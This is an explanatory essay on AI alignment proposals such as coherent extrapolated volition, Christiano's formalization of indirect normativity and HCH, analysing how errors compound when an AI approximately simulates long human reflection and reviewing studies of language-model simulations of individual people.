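# How errors build up when human reflection is simulated approximately

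## What is being simulated, and why only approximately

Idealized reflection is the thinking a person would do with more time, knowledge and help than anyone really has. Some researchers in AI alignment, the field that works on getting AI systems to pursue what people want, have proposed that an AI should aim at whatever people would value after such reflection. Since nobody can finish this thinking in practice, a model of a person would have to do it step by step, or the AI would have to forecast where it would lead. The model will get some steps wrong, and each step starts from the result of the one before. Whether the final conclusion can be trusted depends on whether later steps correct these mistakes or make them worse.

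The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the general approach indirect normativity. The EA Forum's *Indirect normativity* defines it as specifying an AI's values indirectly, for example as what a rational agent would value under idealized conditions. The direct approach would be to write the values down.

### Why anyone would define a goal this way

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, a 2004 essay by the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, argues against writing human values directly into a machine, though this may look easier than simulating reflection. Human psychology contains hundreds of drives. If there are 245, and programmers copy ten of them a little sloppily, the machine will pursue those ten and ignore the other 235. It might, for instance, keep everyone from harm by taking away their liberty.

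He also worried that a list of principles written in any given year would preserve that year's mistakes. Someone from 1800 would find much of the America of 2000 appalling, and people today presumably accept some practices that their descendants will regard as crimes.

The alternative is to define the goal without knowing what it is. *Indirect decision theory*, on Arbital, a website that explained ideas in mathematics and AI alignment, defines the utility U(w) of a possible world w as how good the page's author would judge w to be after an idealized process of reflection. The AI should take the action that maximizes the expected value of U. Nobody can write out U, but the definition still picks out one function, just as "the digit of pi at position 10^30" picks out one digit that nobody has computed. An AI can hold better or worse beliefs about U and act on them.

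### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky's version, coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), starts from an example in which a man called Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. Fred asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is there, but it is in box B. Giving him box A would follow his decision but wouldn't get him the diamond. In Yudkowsky's sense of "volition", Fred wants box B, because he would ask for it if he knew where the diamond was.

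That extrapolation is so short that hardly anyone would notice it. Yudkowsky then makes Fred a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of artificial intelligence, and asks instead how a benevolent AI should be coded. To answer, Fred has to learn several disciplines, resolve moral questions he doesn't yet know how to ask, and perhaps become smarter. Yudkowsky thinks this would take years even with a crash course, and that different possible futures of Fred would probably write different AIs.

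CEV is the long version, for all of humanity at once. As a procedure it goes roughly like this:

1. The AI collects what it can about each person. This might be a complete readout of the brain or only an approximate model of the mind.
2. It extrapolates the model. The person in the model learns the facts they lack, thinks for longer, becomes more the person they wished to be, and does all this in the company of other people who are changing too. Yudkowsky did not want to know what each of us would conclude alone in a padded cell.
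3. It estimates what the extrapolated person would want, and how predictable that is.
4. It looks for wishes on which many extrapolated people agree, and acts on those.
5. If the extrapolated people would prefer a different procedure, or none, the AI replaces the procedure or shuts it down.

When a reader asked how step 2 could work, Yudkowsky described the ideal that the AI would be approximating: insert the new knowledge into a person's mind, have them think for a year, and see what their opinion would be after fifty years of growing up. The AI has to predict the result well enough, without acting all this out. He wanted the question set up so that predicting the result would be an ordinary matter of fact.

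He named three ways the prediction could go wrong: spread (unpredictability), muddle (self-contradiction) and distance (how far the result lies from anything the person would now recognize). If the chaos grew too high, a young AI was not to guess, but to leave the problem pending, call a programmer or shut down. He was open about the design being provisional. CEV was meant as a starting procedure that would ask humanity what procedure it wanted, and he wrote that he might scrap the whole idea in 2005.

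### Christiano's formalization

CEV leaves the extrapolation step undefined. Yudkowsky himself described it as "something complicated" that happens between the brain data and the answer. Eight years later, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano tried to give a mathematically precise definition in *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012). He claimed only that it was, to his knowledge, the first precise specification of a goal that met a "not terrible" bar, meaning that an AI pursuing it without caveats would not obviously do something awful. He did not consider it an adequate solution.

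He introduced it to the forum LessWrong in a short post, *Formalizing value extrapolation*, and the post and the discussion under it give the procedure:

1. Take measurements of one person's brain. Define H as the model that an exhaustive search finds to explain the data. H is now a mathematical stand-in for that person.
2. Define T, an idealized computer with no limit on time or memory. A Turing machine would do, or a version of the programming language Python with unlimited memory.
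3. Put H in a virtual environment with access to T. The simulated person can build somewhere pleasant to live, make copies of themselves or emulate other people for company, and run any program they can write.
4. Let them deliberate for as long as they need, until they settle what is to be valued and output a specification of it. Christiano expected this output to be a definition of a single number, which the AI outside would then try to control.
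5. The AI outside never runs any of this. It reasons about what H and T would output, as a mathematician reasons about a program too long to execute, and acts accordingly.

Step 5 is less odd than it sounds. Even an AI that could not come close to computing the output could be confident that torturing people would score badly, because knowing what sort of person H is would be enough to tell.

Christiano defined human values this way partly because of urgency. A philosopher would want a lot of insight before committing to any definition, but if a catastrophe is near, it makes sense to spend the available effort on survival and leave the philosophy to a hypothetical person with unlimited time. He added that nobody should want to run an AI with the values he had laid out. The merit of the definition was that people could now raise concrete objections to it.

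*Extrapolating values without outsourcing*, a critical post from the same year, complained that Christiano had formalized only the safe outsourcing of value extrapolation to simulated people, and that the real work was to understand how humans make decisions and idealize those decisions by their own standards. The description is fair, since the formalization contains no theory of human values. Whether that is a fault depends on whether someone can produce such a theory in time. Without one, everything depends on H, the stand-in for the human, and if H reflects badly, nothing else in the definition would catch the error.

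Other readers of *Formalizing value extrapolation* worried about the reflection itself. One thought the system might behave chaotically. The person has to create their surroundings from scratch, so an early choice of environment shapes every later choice and perhaps changes their character. Another doubted that one person could found a society of copies and also keep everyone's values, including their own, from drifting. Christiano conceded a related point, that someone who discovers they live in a hypothetical may well change their mind about how much hypothetical people matter. The arguments on both sides are speculative, since nobody has tried anything of the kind. But the worry about chaos matters directly for approximation. If a real person's conclusions after a century depend on a small choice in the first week, a model that gets the first week slightly wrong will reach a different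 conclusion even if it makes no mistakes after that.

The simulated person could make an irreversible mistake by typing a program into T that never finishes. This would hang the terminal and end the deliberation with no result, in Christiano's words "with catastrophic consequences". To minimize the chance of this happening by accident, he let the person safely run any program that takes less than, say, a million years. He could not extend this protection to every program, because the person should eventually be able to run programs of any length.

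### Humans consulting copies of themselves

A later idea of Christiano's replaces one very long life with many short ones. Arbital's *Humans consulting HCH* describes a person who answers questions with the help of a machine, which answers any question by perfectly imitating what that same person would say if they had the same machine. The person is therefore consulting a copy, who can consult further copies, and so on. Christiano called this process HCH, a recursive acronym for "humans consulting HCH".

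The thinking now forms a tree. Suppose everyone in it splits their question into ten sub-questions, six levels deep. The tree then contains 1,111,111 short sessions of thought, about a million of them at the bottom, but any one piece of reasoning passes through at most seven people on its way to the top. Errors can occur in about as many places as they could if a single reflector thought for a million sessions in a row, but the chains they can travel along are much shorter.

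Arbital calls HCH "a pretty problematic model" of a person's enlightened judgment, though one with few rivals. HCH also can't be built, because no machine imitates anyone perfectly. A buildable version replaces the perfect imitation at every node of the tree with the output of some prediction algorithm P, so each predicted person consults other predictions. Such a system can't be more capable than P, and Christiano thought it unclear whether it would keep reflecting the human's judgment. Amplification and distillation, a training method in which models learn to imitate a person who consults many copies of an earlier model, comes from the same line of thought.

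### Reflective steps and the horizon

To say anything exact about errors, the process needs dividing up. Write x₀ for the person's state at the start: their memories, beliefs and notes, and whatever they think so far. A reflective step takes the present state, lets the person think for a short time, and produces the next one. If F stands for a step of the reference process, the real or idealized reflection that the simulation ought to match, then

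x₁ = F(x₀), x₂ = F(x₁), and so on up to x_T.

T is the horizon, the number of steps before someone reads off the conclusion. The simulated person starts from the same x₀ but follows a slightly different rule G, passing through states y₁ = G(x₀), y₂ = G(y₁), up to y_T. The one-step error, ε, is how far G departs from F when both start from the same state. After the first step they start from different states, because the model works from its own previous output, a state the real person might never have been in. The quantity that matters is the distance between y_T and x_T.

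The length of a step is a convention, but a value of ε means nothing until that length is fixed. If a step is one hour, counting day and night, a thousand steps cover about six weeks and a million cover 114 years. Yudkowsky's fifty years of growing up come to about 438,000 one-hour steps or some 26 million one-minute steps, and each of the shorter steps must be more accurate.

### Why G is never F

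The model of the person is imperfect to begin with. In Christiano's definition, H is whatever model the search finds to explain the brain data, and two models can fit all the data and still behave differently in a situation the measurements never covered. This problem is worse for a model that learns to imitate someone from records of their behaviour, because nobody's records include a century of careful thought with an unlimited computer.

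Better measurement would help only up to a point. Yudkowsky held that people cannot be simulated perfectly with any amount of computing power, because quantum events push a brain one way or another. Even for minds running on hardware sealed off from the outside world, he saw no way to extrapolate humanity perfectly without running the process. There are also ethical reasons to limit detail, since a sufficiently detailed simulation might itself be a person, with a person's claims against being created and used in this way. If the AI may use only models too coarse to be conscious, that limits how accurately it can simulate individuals. He worried that the restriction might also bias the result systematically, for instance on the moral question of what counts as a conscious simulation. Such a bias is worse than random noise of the same size, because it pushes in the same direction every time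 the question comes up.

The process is also too long to run. In Christiano's version the simulated person may use any amount of computation, so no physical machine could run the simulation, and the AI has to predict the outcome by some shortcut. One commenter on *Formalizing value extrapolation* used a thought experiment to test how much the definition helps with that. Suppose the AI receives only a cryptographic hash of the brain data, a short code computed from it, and the definition of H begins with a brute-force search for the data that produced the hash. The definition still picks out the same person, and humans can still tell that this person would condemn torture, but an AI that cannot break the hash learns nothing about the person from the definition. Christiano's proposal had already suggested that an AI unable to do this reasoning itself could use the models people have of one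 another, or ask people directly. The commenter doubted that the AI could use such models, because it would first have to form a usable model of a human, which seemed implausible with the computing power it might start with. The commenter also doubted that asking would work, because people could hardly answer the AI's questions when they don't know how to formalize what "torture" means. Even if these fallbacks work for torture, they help much less with conclusions that no living person has reached, and those are the reason for simulating a long reflection.

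Yudkowsky thought an approximate extrapolation could be good enough. His example was one that gives 99% confidence that a perfect extrapolation would show between 78% and 82% of humanity agreeing on some proposition. He acknowledged that enough unpredictability would rule out CEV as a solution, since there would then be no fact worth calling "what humanity wanted".

### A thousand steps, or a million

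Suppose each step is 99.9% right. What can anyone say about the conclusion after a thousand steps, or after a million?

Knowing that each step of a simulation is "99.9% right" is not enough to tell whether its conclusion is right. If the figure means that one step in a thousand goes wrong, at random and independently of the others, the chance of a thousand steps without an error is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. For a million steps, it is below 10^-400. But a single wrong step often doesn't spoil everything after it. Someone who makes a slip in the tenth hour may notice it in the twelfth, or they may adopt a bad principle in the tenth hour and reason from it correctly for a century. The figure could also mean that every step is off by a tenth of a percent and none is exactly right.

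So we can conclude very little from the one-step figure without knowing how mistakes behave once they are in the process. Nobody has run a reflection of this length to find out, but we can compare it with two better-studied cases. In imitation learning, a program learns a task such as driving by copying an expert, and small mistakes carry it into situations the expert never demonstrated. In a chain of models, each trained on the output of the one before, researchers can measure what gets lost from each model to the next.

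## Fix what the simulation has to match

The formula x₁ = F(x₀) assumes that a person's present state determines the next one, which isn't true of a real person. If the same woman could start from the same state twice, her two lines of thought would soon diverge, perhaps because a bird sang outside the window in one of them. The bird is Yudkowsky's example of a small thing that could change what becomes of humanity. If real reflection can end in several places, nobody can call a simulation wrong without first saying which of them it should have reached.

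Suppose that Ana spends a century considering whether people may farm animals for food, and that someone could run that century 100 times. In 70 runs she concludes that animal farming should end (verdict A). In the other 30 she concludes that it is acceptable under strict conditions (verdict B). These invented figures help compare four things that a simulation of Ana could try to match.

| The simulation should match | What counts as an error |
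|---|---|
| The exact course of one run | Any thought that Ana did not have at that point in that run |
| The probability distribution over possible courses | A course that comes up too often or too rarely |
| The set of end points Ana would endorse | A conclusion outside the set, whatever path led there |
| Ana's final verdicts on particular actions | A wrong verdict on an action the AI is considering |

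Matching the exact course is the strictest of these standards, and Ana herself can't meet it. Two real runs of her century reach different verdicts with probability 2 × 0.7 × 0.3, or 42%, so a perfect model of Ana would fail a comparison with one real run that often. A crude model that always answered A would fail only 30% of the time, and so would score better on this test than the perfect model.

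The probability distribution avoids this problem, but somebody has to decide whether only the noise in Ana's brain may vary between runs, or also the weather, her company and the books she happens to read first. Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, imagines a man, Bob, who settles his values by setting up a "moral parliament", in which representatives of different moral views negotiate and vote. Which kind of parliament Bob sets up might depend on what he had for breakfast. Letting breakfast vary between runs then gives a wider distribution than keeping it fixed. A figure for the model's error means little until someone has decided what may vary.

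A more forgiving standard accepts every end point that Ana would endorse. Yudkowsky thought that different starting definitions of volition might lead to different self-consistent final ones, each the best by its own criterion, and his response was "okay. Whatever", provided that people ended up somewhere nice to live. But the standard depends on which Ana does the endorsing. If it is Ana at the end of the century, almost any end point passes. Carlsmith points out that someone brainwashed into maximizing paperclips could easily come to regard the brainwashing as the moment they saw the light. A simulated Ana who slips into fanaticism in the third year could likewise approve of her own history in the hundredth. Present-day Ana will reject the fanatic's conclusions, but she may also reject conclusions that she would have come to understand.

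The last option is to ignore the reasoning and compare only verdicts on actions. Christiano has suggested that the reflecting person could output a function that gives each possible action a number between 0 and 1. Nobody would then need to decide beforehand what sort of thing a theory of value is. Two runs of Ana that disagree about the nature of pain but give every action the same score would count as the same run. The simulation would have much less to match, and for many decisions the difference between A and B won't matter. But a model would also pass if it reached Ana's verdicts for reasons she would reject, and such a model may go wrong on unfamiliar actions.

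For someone judging whether to trust the result, the most workable target is probably the probability of Ana reaching each possible verdict on the actions at issue. The simulation's individual thoughts can then differ from hers, but it still has to be right about how settled her verdicts are.

### Spread, muddle and distance

Yudkowsky illustrated spread with a banana. You might predictably want one tomorrow, predictably not want one, or predictably have a 30% chance of wanting one. He counts the 30% as spread whether it depends on variables that are random at the quantum level, fixed but unknown, or too hard to compute.

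Anyone judging a simulation needs to separate quantum randomness from unknown facts and missing computing power. Quantum randomness would make Ana's own runs differ. The other two are limits of the forecaster, which a better brain scan or a faster computer would reduce. So a forecast of "70% A" could mean that Ana might go either way. It could also mean that she would reach A every time, and the remaining 30% comes only from what the model is missing.

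The difference matters under CEV. Where humanity's course isn't yet predictable, Yudkowsky wanted the AI to leave options open and wait for people to decide. If a simulation gives A a 99% chance when the real Ana splits 70 to 30, the AI could settle a question she is still undecided on.

Long reflection can make the spread very large, as it does for the hunter-gatherer Fred, who would probably write different AIs in different possible futures. Yudkowsky was thinking of Fred's "Everett branches", the versions of him in the parallel histories that one interpretation of quantum mechanics describes. Each of these Freds is the real Fred, so the differences between them are not simulation errors. If a simulated Fred writes a different AI from the one some particular real Fred wrote, that alone is not evidence against the simulation. An AI that no real Fred would write, or that real Freds write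 far less often than simulated ones do, would count against it.

Reflection can also narrow the spread. Yudkowsky's example is someone who can't choose between Detroit and Salt Lake City, but would predictably move to Australia if they were a nicer person. But uncertainty about what kind of person to become can affect hundreds or millions of later decisions. A model that misjudges the odds of that choice will misjudge the odds of every decision that depends on it.

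In Yudkowsky's example of muddle, you wouldn't want a banana if you got one tomorrow, but if you didn't get one you would complain indignantly that you had wanted it. Fred is muddled too if he refuses to consider that the diamond might be in box B, refuses to discuss what should happen if it is, and would still be outraged to find box A empty. A simulation biased towards sensible answers might remove this muddle. The simulated Fred would look like an improvement, but the change would be an error unless the real Fred would also have resolved his muddle.

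Distance describes how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the present person, and whether firm steps led to it. At short distance, the person would readily agree after an explanation. At medium distance, they would need long education and argument before the conclusion became obvious in hindsight. At long distance, they would find it "not outrageous or annoying, but blankly incomprehensible".

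Yudkowsky illustrates medium distance with Fred's decision to murder Steve. Fred says that Steve hurts people and needs to be stopped. The AI looks into Fred's mind and finds that his real motive is hatred, that he believes hatred never justifies killing, and that he hopes to outgrow hatred altogether. A Fred with less hatred would be horrified by the plan, so Yudkowsky leaves the murder out of Fred's volition.

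Distance also limits who can check the simulation. At short distance someone can ask Fred, but at long distance he can't help, because a correct conclusion and a botched one may look equally strange to him. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants to fill the world with light bouncing between tiny mirrors, for reasons that no human concept can express, and who tells him that creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. Carlsmith wonders whether this successor has seen something precious or gone wrong. If the successor came from an approximate simulation, it may also be that no real line of Carlsmith's reflection leads to him.

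As a precaution, Yudkowsky proposed that distance and spread should weaken "do this" much faster than "don't do that". Suppose there is an 80% chance that our unimaginably distant future selves attach huge value to cheesecake, for no reason we can understand. He thought this might be a poor reason to fill everyone's life with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop people destroying the cheesecakes that exist. If the simulation is wrong about cheesecake, protecting the existing ones would do little harm.

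### How far the model is from the person

Since Ana's own runs differ, a fair test compares the model's variation with hers. The total variation distance does this. If P(v) is the probability that Ana reaches verdict v, and Q(v) is the probability that the model reaches it, then

d(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(v) − Q(v)|,

with the sum running over all verdicts. The distance is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they have no verdict in common. It also equals the largest gap between the probabilities that P and Q give to any set of verdicts.

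Suppose the model reaches A in 66% of runs and B in 34%. The distance is ½ (|0.70 − 0.66| + |0.30 − 0.34|) = 0.04. This error is small compared with Ana's own variation. Two real runs of Ana disagree 42% of the time, and a run of the model disagrees with a run of Ana 43.6% of the time. Given a single verdict that is equally likely to come from Ana or the model, the best possible guess about its source would be right 52% of the time. The crude model that always answers A, which did well against a single run, is at a distance of 0.30.

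Now take a second model that is also at a distance of 0.04, but reaches a verdict that Ana never reaches.

| Verdict | Ana | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: farming should end | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| B: farming is acceptable under strict conditions | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| C: animal suffering is good and there should be more of it | 0 | 0 | 0.04 |
| Distance from Ana | 0 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

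Both models move four percentage points of probability away from A, Model 1 to a verdict that Ana often reaches anyway and Model 2 to a monstrous one. The total variation distance is the same for both, because it measures how much probability moved and not what the verdicts would lead to.

Suppose that acting on A is worth 1, on B 0.9 and on C 0. Ana's runs are then worth 0.97 on average, Model 1's 0.966 and Model 2's 0.93, so Model 2 loses ten times as much value as Model 1. When all outcomes lie on a scale from 0 to 1, the average loss cannot exceed the distance, and Model 2's loss of 0.04 reaches that limit. So a small distance is reassuring if the worst outcome is tolerable. But if C were a catastrophe a thousand times worse than the gap between 0 and 1, a 4% chance of it would outweigh everything else in the table.

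Accuracy doesn't make a verdict good. If the real Ana reached the bad verdict C in 4% of her runs, a perfect simulation would too. The mistake would be in choosing Ana's reflection as the goal, not in the model.

The two kinds of error also differ in how easily a test would find them. Telling a rate of 66% from one of 70% by the usual statistical standards (a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference) would take about 2,100 runs each of Ana and the model. A hundred runs of Model 2 would have a 98% chance of producing verdict C at least once, but showing that Ana would never reach C is much harder. If she didn't reach it in 300 runs, that would only rule out, with 95% confidence, a rate above about 1%. No one can run Ana's century even once, so such comparisons are possible only over short stretches of thought.

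### Kosoy's objection and Christiano's reply

In an online exchange with Christiano, Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, pointed out that exactly predicting a very long deliberation may be computationally infeasible. It is then hard to say what would count as a valid "approximate prediction" without specifying the goal in some other way.

The example of Ana shows why this may be circular. To say that Model 2 was worse than Model 1, we had to put values on A, B and C. But the point of simulating Ana's reflection was to find out what was valuable.

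Christiano fixed the reference process by letting reflection continue until we expect it to have converged adequately. This requires no theory of how a person's mind or values are structured, only the ability to predict what will happen as they reflect. If the goal belongs to a committee, the committee's reflection includes any discussions it has to reach a compromise.

Christiano, too, assumed that exact prediction is infeasible. He wanted the AI to maximize the expected value of the reflection's result, U, as in Arbital's definition, rather than produce one approximate version of the reflection and obey it. He considered maximizing expected value the appropriate notion of approximate prediction. Suppose the AI thinks there is a 70% chance that the reflection would score an action 1 and a 30% chance that it would score it 0. The action's expected score is 0.7, so the AI should prefer another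 action that it is sure would score 0.8.

This removes some of the circularity, because the weights come from U. A mistake about a question that hardly affects U matters little, and nobody has to draw up a separate list of important verdicts. But the method depends on the AI's probabilities being accurate. Another participant in the discussion noted that people can test short-term predictions of human behaviour against reality, but can't get that feedback on a procedure for extracting someone's values. An AI could be badly overconfident about U for a long time without any observation to correct it.

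Kosoy also pointed out that, to the AI, the simulated reflection is an arbitrary program, with no obvious structure to help it guess the output. She suspected that building an AI to maximize a goal defined this way was infeasible for fundamental reasons. Christiano agreed that no known technique could do it, but not that it was impossible. Kosoy did, however, come to think that using long deliberation to define preferences over actions might be viable, though it would have its own difficulties.

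A single run of Ana converges when she stops changing her mind, but all hundred runs could converge without agreeing, with 70 settled firmly on A and 30 on B. Christiano suggested that people might have conflicting preferences about their own preferences, which would evolve differently depending on the path reflection took. More time wouldn't necessarily make such a person's runs agree. Christiano's 2012 formalization could still produce a single output if it fixed every detail in advance, including any random numbers, but that output would come from only one of the hundred runs.

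### If no end point is privileged

Carlsmith takes this kind of worry further in criticizing the view that something is valuable for you because an idealized version of you would value it. The view depends on a particular way of idealizing people, and he looks in three places for one.

He first tries a standard that doesn't depend on your attitudes, such as giving you full information. But information alone doesn't settle conflicts between things you value for their own sake, and the order in which you learn the facts may affect where you end up. If you rely on your current attitudes instead, you may be as torn about how to reflect as about anything else, and there is no room for your preferred method to be a mistake. Relying on your idealized attitudes is circular, like holding a vote on the best voting system and insisting that the vote use the best voting system. Wherever the process stops,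 the stopping point looks arbitrary. For example, it is unclear why ten copies of you should think for a thousand years rather than a hundred copies for a billion.

Carlsmith accepts that there is something a given person would do in any fully specified situation, but denies that any one of these situations has special authority. So once a procedure is specified, how often Ana would reach A under it is a matter of fact, and a simulation can get it wrong. A simulation can also be perfectly accurate about a procedure that Ana would have no reason to accept, and improving the model of Ana would not fix that.

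The acceptable procedures also don't have to agree on everything. Carlsmith doubts that many of his idealized selves would try to eat as many bricks as they could, and thinks that torturing cats would be a mistake for him because none of his remotely plausible idealized selves wants it. Suppose that the acceptable ways for Ana to reflect lead to A in anywhere from 60% to 80% of runs, and never lead to C. Model 1, with its 66%, is then as good as exact, since some acceptable procedure gives that figure. Model 2 is still at least 0.04 from all of them, because none gives C any probability. Indeterminacy therefore excuses errors of the first kind, but it doesn't reduce the error of sometimes reaching the monstrous verdict.

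The procedures might also converge. Kosoy, for example, imagined aliens who hold red cubes sacred, abhor blue egg-shaped objects and argue about blue cubes. It might still be a logical fact that, given enough time, they would all decide that blue cubes were sacred too. If human disagreements are like this, reflection has a definite answer for the simulation to approximate. Christiano expected the facts about what people want to be much messier. Neither had evidence from any long reflection.

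Some people might argue for acting as if the procedures converge, even without evidence. If they do converge, you gain by deferring to them, and if they don't, you lose nothing because no outcome is better than another. One reader of Carlsmith's essay objected that this holds only for people whose values are still unformed, because someone with firm convictions could give up something worth fighting for in exchange for a more or less arbitrary result. That seems right, so how much a simulation error matters depends partly on how much the person already knows about what they want.

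Carlsmith concludes that at some points people create their values by choosing, with no hidden answer to discover. When a friend was distressed that his idealized self might turn out to be like Voldemort, the Harry Potter villain, Carlsmith replied that the friend could simply reject that self. On this view, Ana may treat her hypothetical selves as advisers, and even a perfect forecast of her reflection has only the authority she gives it. This weakens the case for an AI that acts on the forecast without asking her. She would still need the forecast to be accurate, because she can't sensibly decide how far to trust the conclusions of her reflection if they include some she would never have reached.

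## Measure the error in a single step

Researchers can compare a simulated person's answer to a single question with the real person's answer, but they can't make the same comparison over a century of reflection. Several teams have compared single answers since 2024, mostly using large language models, which are programs that learn from huge amounts of text to continue a piece of writing. They give the model what they know about a person, ask it to answer as that person would, and put the same question to the person.

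### A thousand interviews

Park, Zou and colleagues recruited 1,052 American adults for *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024). An AI interviewer talked to each of them for about two hours about their life, work, family and politics. The participants then answered 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. They also took a personality test, played five economic games for real money and took part in five psychology experiments. To simulate each participant, the researchers put the whole interview transcript into the prompt of OpenAI's GPT-4o and told the model to imitate that person.

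The simulations picked the participant's own answer to 68.85% of the survey questions, compared with 27% expected from random guessing. When the participants answered the questions again two weeks later, 81.25% of their answers matched their first ones. Park and colleagues divided the first figure by the second and reported a "normalized accuracy" of 0.85.

In a 2026 revision they dropped 27 questions that were too close to something the interviewer had asked, and reran the study with Claude Opus 5.5, a much stronger model from Anthropic. These are the results for the 150 remaining questions:

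| What the answers came from | Match with the person's first answers |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35.2% |
| Model given age, gender, race and politics | 60.4% |
| Model given the interview | 69.4% |
| Model given the interview and the person's other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person, two weeks later | 79.5% |

GPT-4o, given the interviews, scored 65.6% on the same questions, about four points below the newer model. Letting Opus 5.5 reason for longer made no difference in a trial on 64 participants, while adding the survey answers raised the score by more than three points. For questions like these, the forecasts seem to be limited more by missing information about the person than by computing power.

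A smaller model that the researchers trained further on participants' answers did better still, at 75.2%, but its training included other people's answers to the questions it had to predict. Three of the researchers later co-founded Simile, a company that develops simulations of people, though they had already designed the study and collected the data.

### People disagree with themselves

A simulation can score above 79.5% and still be wrong about the person, so that figure is not a ceiling, and a score of 72.8% doesn't show that a simulation is nearly accurate. Suppose someone would answer "yes" to a question nine times in ten. Two of their answers would agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). A simulation that always says "yes" would agree with them 90% of the time, for a normalized accuracy of 1.10, while a perfect simulation would score 1.00. Ana's crude model, which always answered A,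 had the same advantage.

The simulated people resemble that crude model. When Park and colleagues ran the interview simulations of 200 participants twice, 96% of the survey answers matched, compared with 80% when the participants themselves answered twice. In the economic games the figures were 89% and 53%. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) surveyed the same 30 synthetic respondents 20 times on each of 31 models, and found that 23 of the models were at least as repeatable as the published figure for real people. High repeatability doesn't show that a model answers as a human would.

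The retest figure also depends on how long people wait before answering again. It includes real changes of mind, so *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) treats it as a lower bound on how reliable people's answers are. On 108 of 131 shared questions, Park and colleagues found higher consistency over two weeks than an older study found by re-interviewing people over several years.

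The match rates can still give a rough value for ε, the one-step error, if one answer counts as a step. As with Ana's verdicts, P is the person's distribution over answers, Q the simulation's, and d the distance between them. If the person's two answers are independent draws from P, they agree with probability Σ P(v)². The simulation agrees with the person with probability Σ P(v)Q(v). The difference between these sums can't be larger than d, and d can't be larger than the rate at which the simulation and the person disagree. So, averaged over people and questions,

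79.5% − 72.8% ≤ d ≤ 100% − 72.8%,

which puts the average error between about 7 and 27 percentage points per answer. The lower limit would be too high if participants remembered what they had said two weeks earlier. Even so, 7 points is some 70 times the error of a step that is "99.9% right".

Asking the model for probabilities might work better than asking it for answers. On the survey questions, Opus 5.5's stated probabilities were well calibrated across many people and questions, so answers it called 70% likely were right about 70% of the time. This is encouraging for Christiano's proposal that the AI should maximize an expected value instead of obeying one simulated run. But calibration across many people doesn't show whether a 70% forecast for one person reflects variation in that person's own answers or the model's lack of information about them.

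### A good average can hide a bad likeness

A simulated population can match the real one even when many individual answers are wrong. If half of a town favours a new road and half opposes it, a simulation that gets every resident's view backwards still produces a 50-50 split. The data contain a milder case. On survey questions whose options have no natural order, the simulated crowd's answers were only 0.04 away from the real crowd's in total variation distance, although about one individual answer in six was wrong. Ana's two models were the same distance from Ana, but here the distance is between two populations.

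The most thorough check on individuals so far uses "digital twins", models of particular people built from their questionnaire answers. Twin-2K-500, a public dataset from 2025, contains more than 2,000 Americans' answers to over 500 questions. According to *Mind the Gaps* (2026), the twins built from it reached an individual accuracy of 0.717, or 87.7% of the human ceiling. This resembles the interview study's result, but nobody had compared the twins with simpler models that knew less about each person.

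Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, compared people's answers with those of their digital twins. They invited the people back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, on subjects from hiring algorithms to luxury goods, and gave the twins the same questions. To score accuracy, they divided the average gap between the two answers by the length of the scale and subtracted the result from one. On a scale from 1 to 7, which has a length of 6, a twin that answers 6 when the person said 5 scores 0.833.

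| What the model knew | Accuracy | Correlation with the person's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random answers) | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| Nothing about the person (ordinary model) | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Over 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |

Adding hundreds of personal answers to 14 demographic facts barely improved accuracy. It helped more with the correlation, which measures whether the twins of people who score high also score high. Peng and colleagues explain the difference with two people who rate their lack of control at 2 and 4 out of 7. A model that knows only their demographics might give both a 3, which is one point off for each. A twin might give them 3 and 5, which is also one point off for each but puts them in the right order. A correlation of 0.20 is still weak, about as strong as the one between height and intelligence.

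Which correlation a study reports also matters. Researchers can correlate simulated and real answers across people for one question, or across many questions for one person, which gives a profile correlation. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) measures the two separately. In the economic games of Park and colleagues, the interview simulations had a profile correlation of 0.48 with their participants, but much of that came from predicting which games make people hand over more money. Within each game, where the simulation has to predict who gives more than whom, the correlation was 0.11, compared with 0.44 between the participants' own two sessions.

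Later work has gone further in training models on human data. In *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*, Ye, Huo and colleagues (2026) trained a model called Chiron on some 268,000 records from questionnaires, personal writing and experiments. It predicted individual behaviour in 29 domains with a mean accuracy of 0.504, against 0.393 to 0.418 for leading general models. The developers ran this evaluation themselves. The gain is real, but much individual behaviour remains unpredicted.

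Chiron's advantage was much larger for groups. In 15 studies it had not seen in training, its average error in the size of experimental effects was 0.224 standard deviations, compared with at least 1.254 for the other models. Ye and colleagues trained it for this by inventing virtual respondents whose answers together match the averages and spreads in published studies. These respondents aren't real people, so learning to reproduce their answers could make Chiron very good at predicting groups without helping it much to predict an individual like Ana.

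### Errors that lean the same way

Random mistakes in a simulation might partly cancel, but many of the mistakes do not look random. In the study by Peng and colleagues, the simulated twins varied less than real people on 154 of the 164 outcomes. The twins differed from the ordinary model, which had no information about the person, by an average of 0.175 of the scale, and from the people they stood for by 0.252. The personal data moved the twins in roughly the right direction, but not far enough.

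Park and colleagues tested for the same faults in 2026. Their fuller simulations, with interviews and survey answers, agreed with the person 73% of the time and with a simulation of nobody in particular 64% of the time, which reverses the earlier result. Part of the reason may be that they were predicting survey answers from other answers to the same survey, whereas the twins faced new studies. Several distortions shrank, but they didn't go away:

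| Measure | Demographics only | Interview and survey | Real people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variation between people's answers (real people = 1) | 0.70 | 0.87 | 1 |
| Error in the average answer, in standard deviations | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0 |
| How closely attitudes follow political ideology | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
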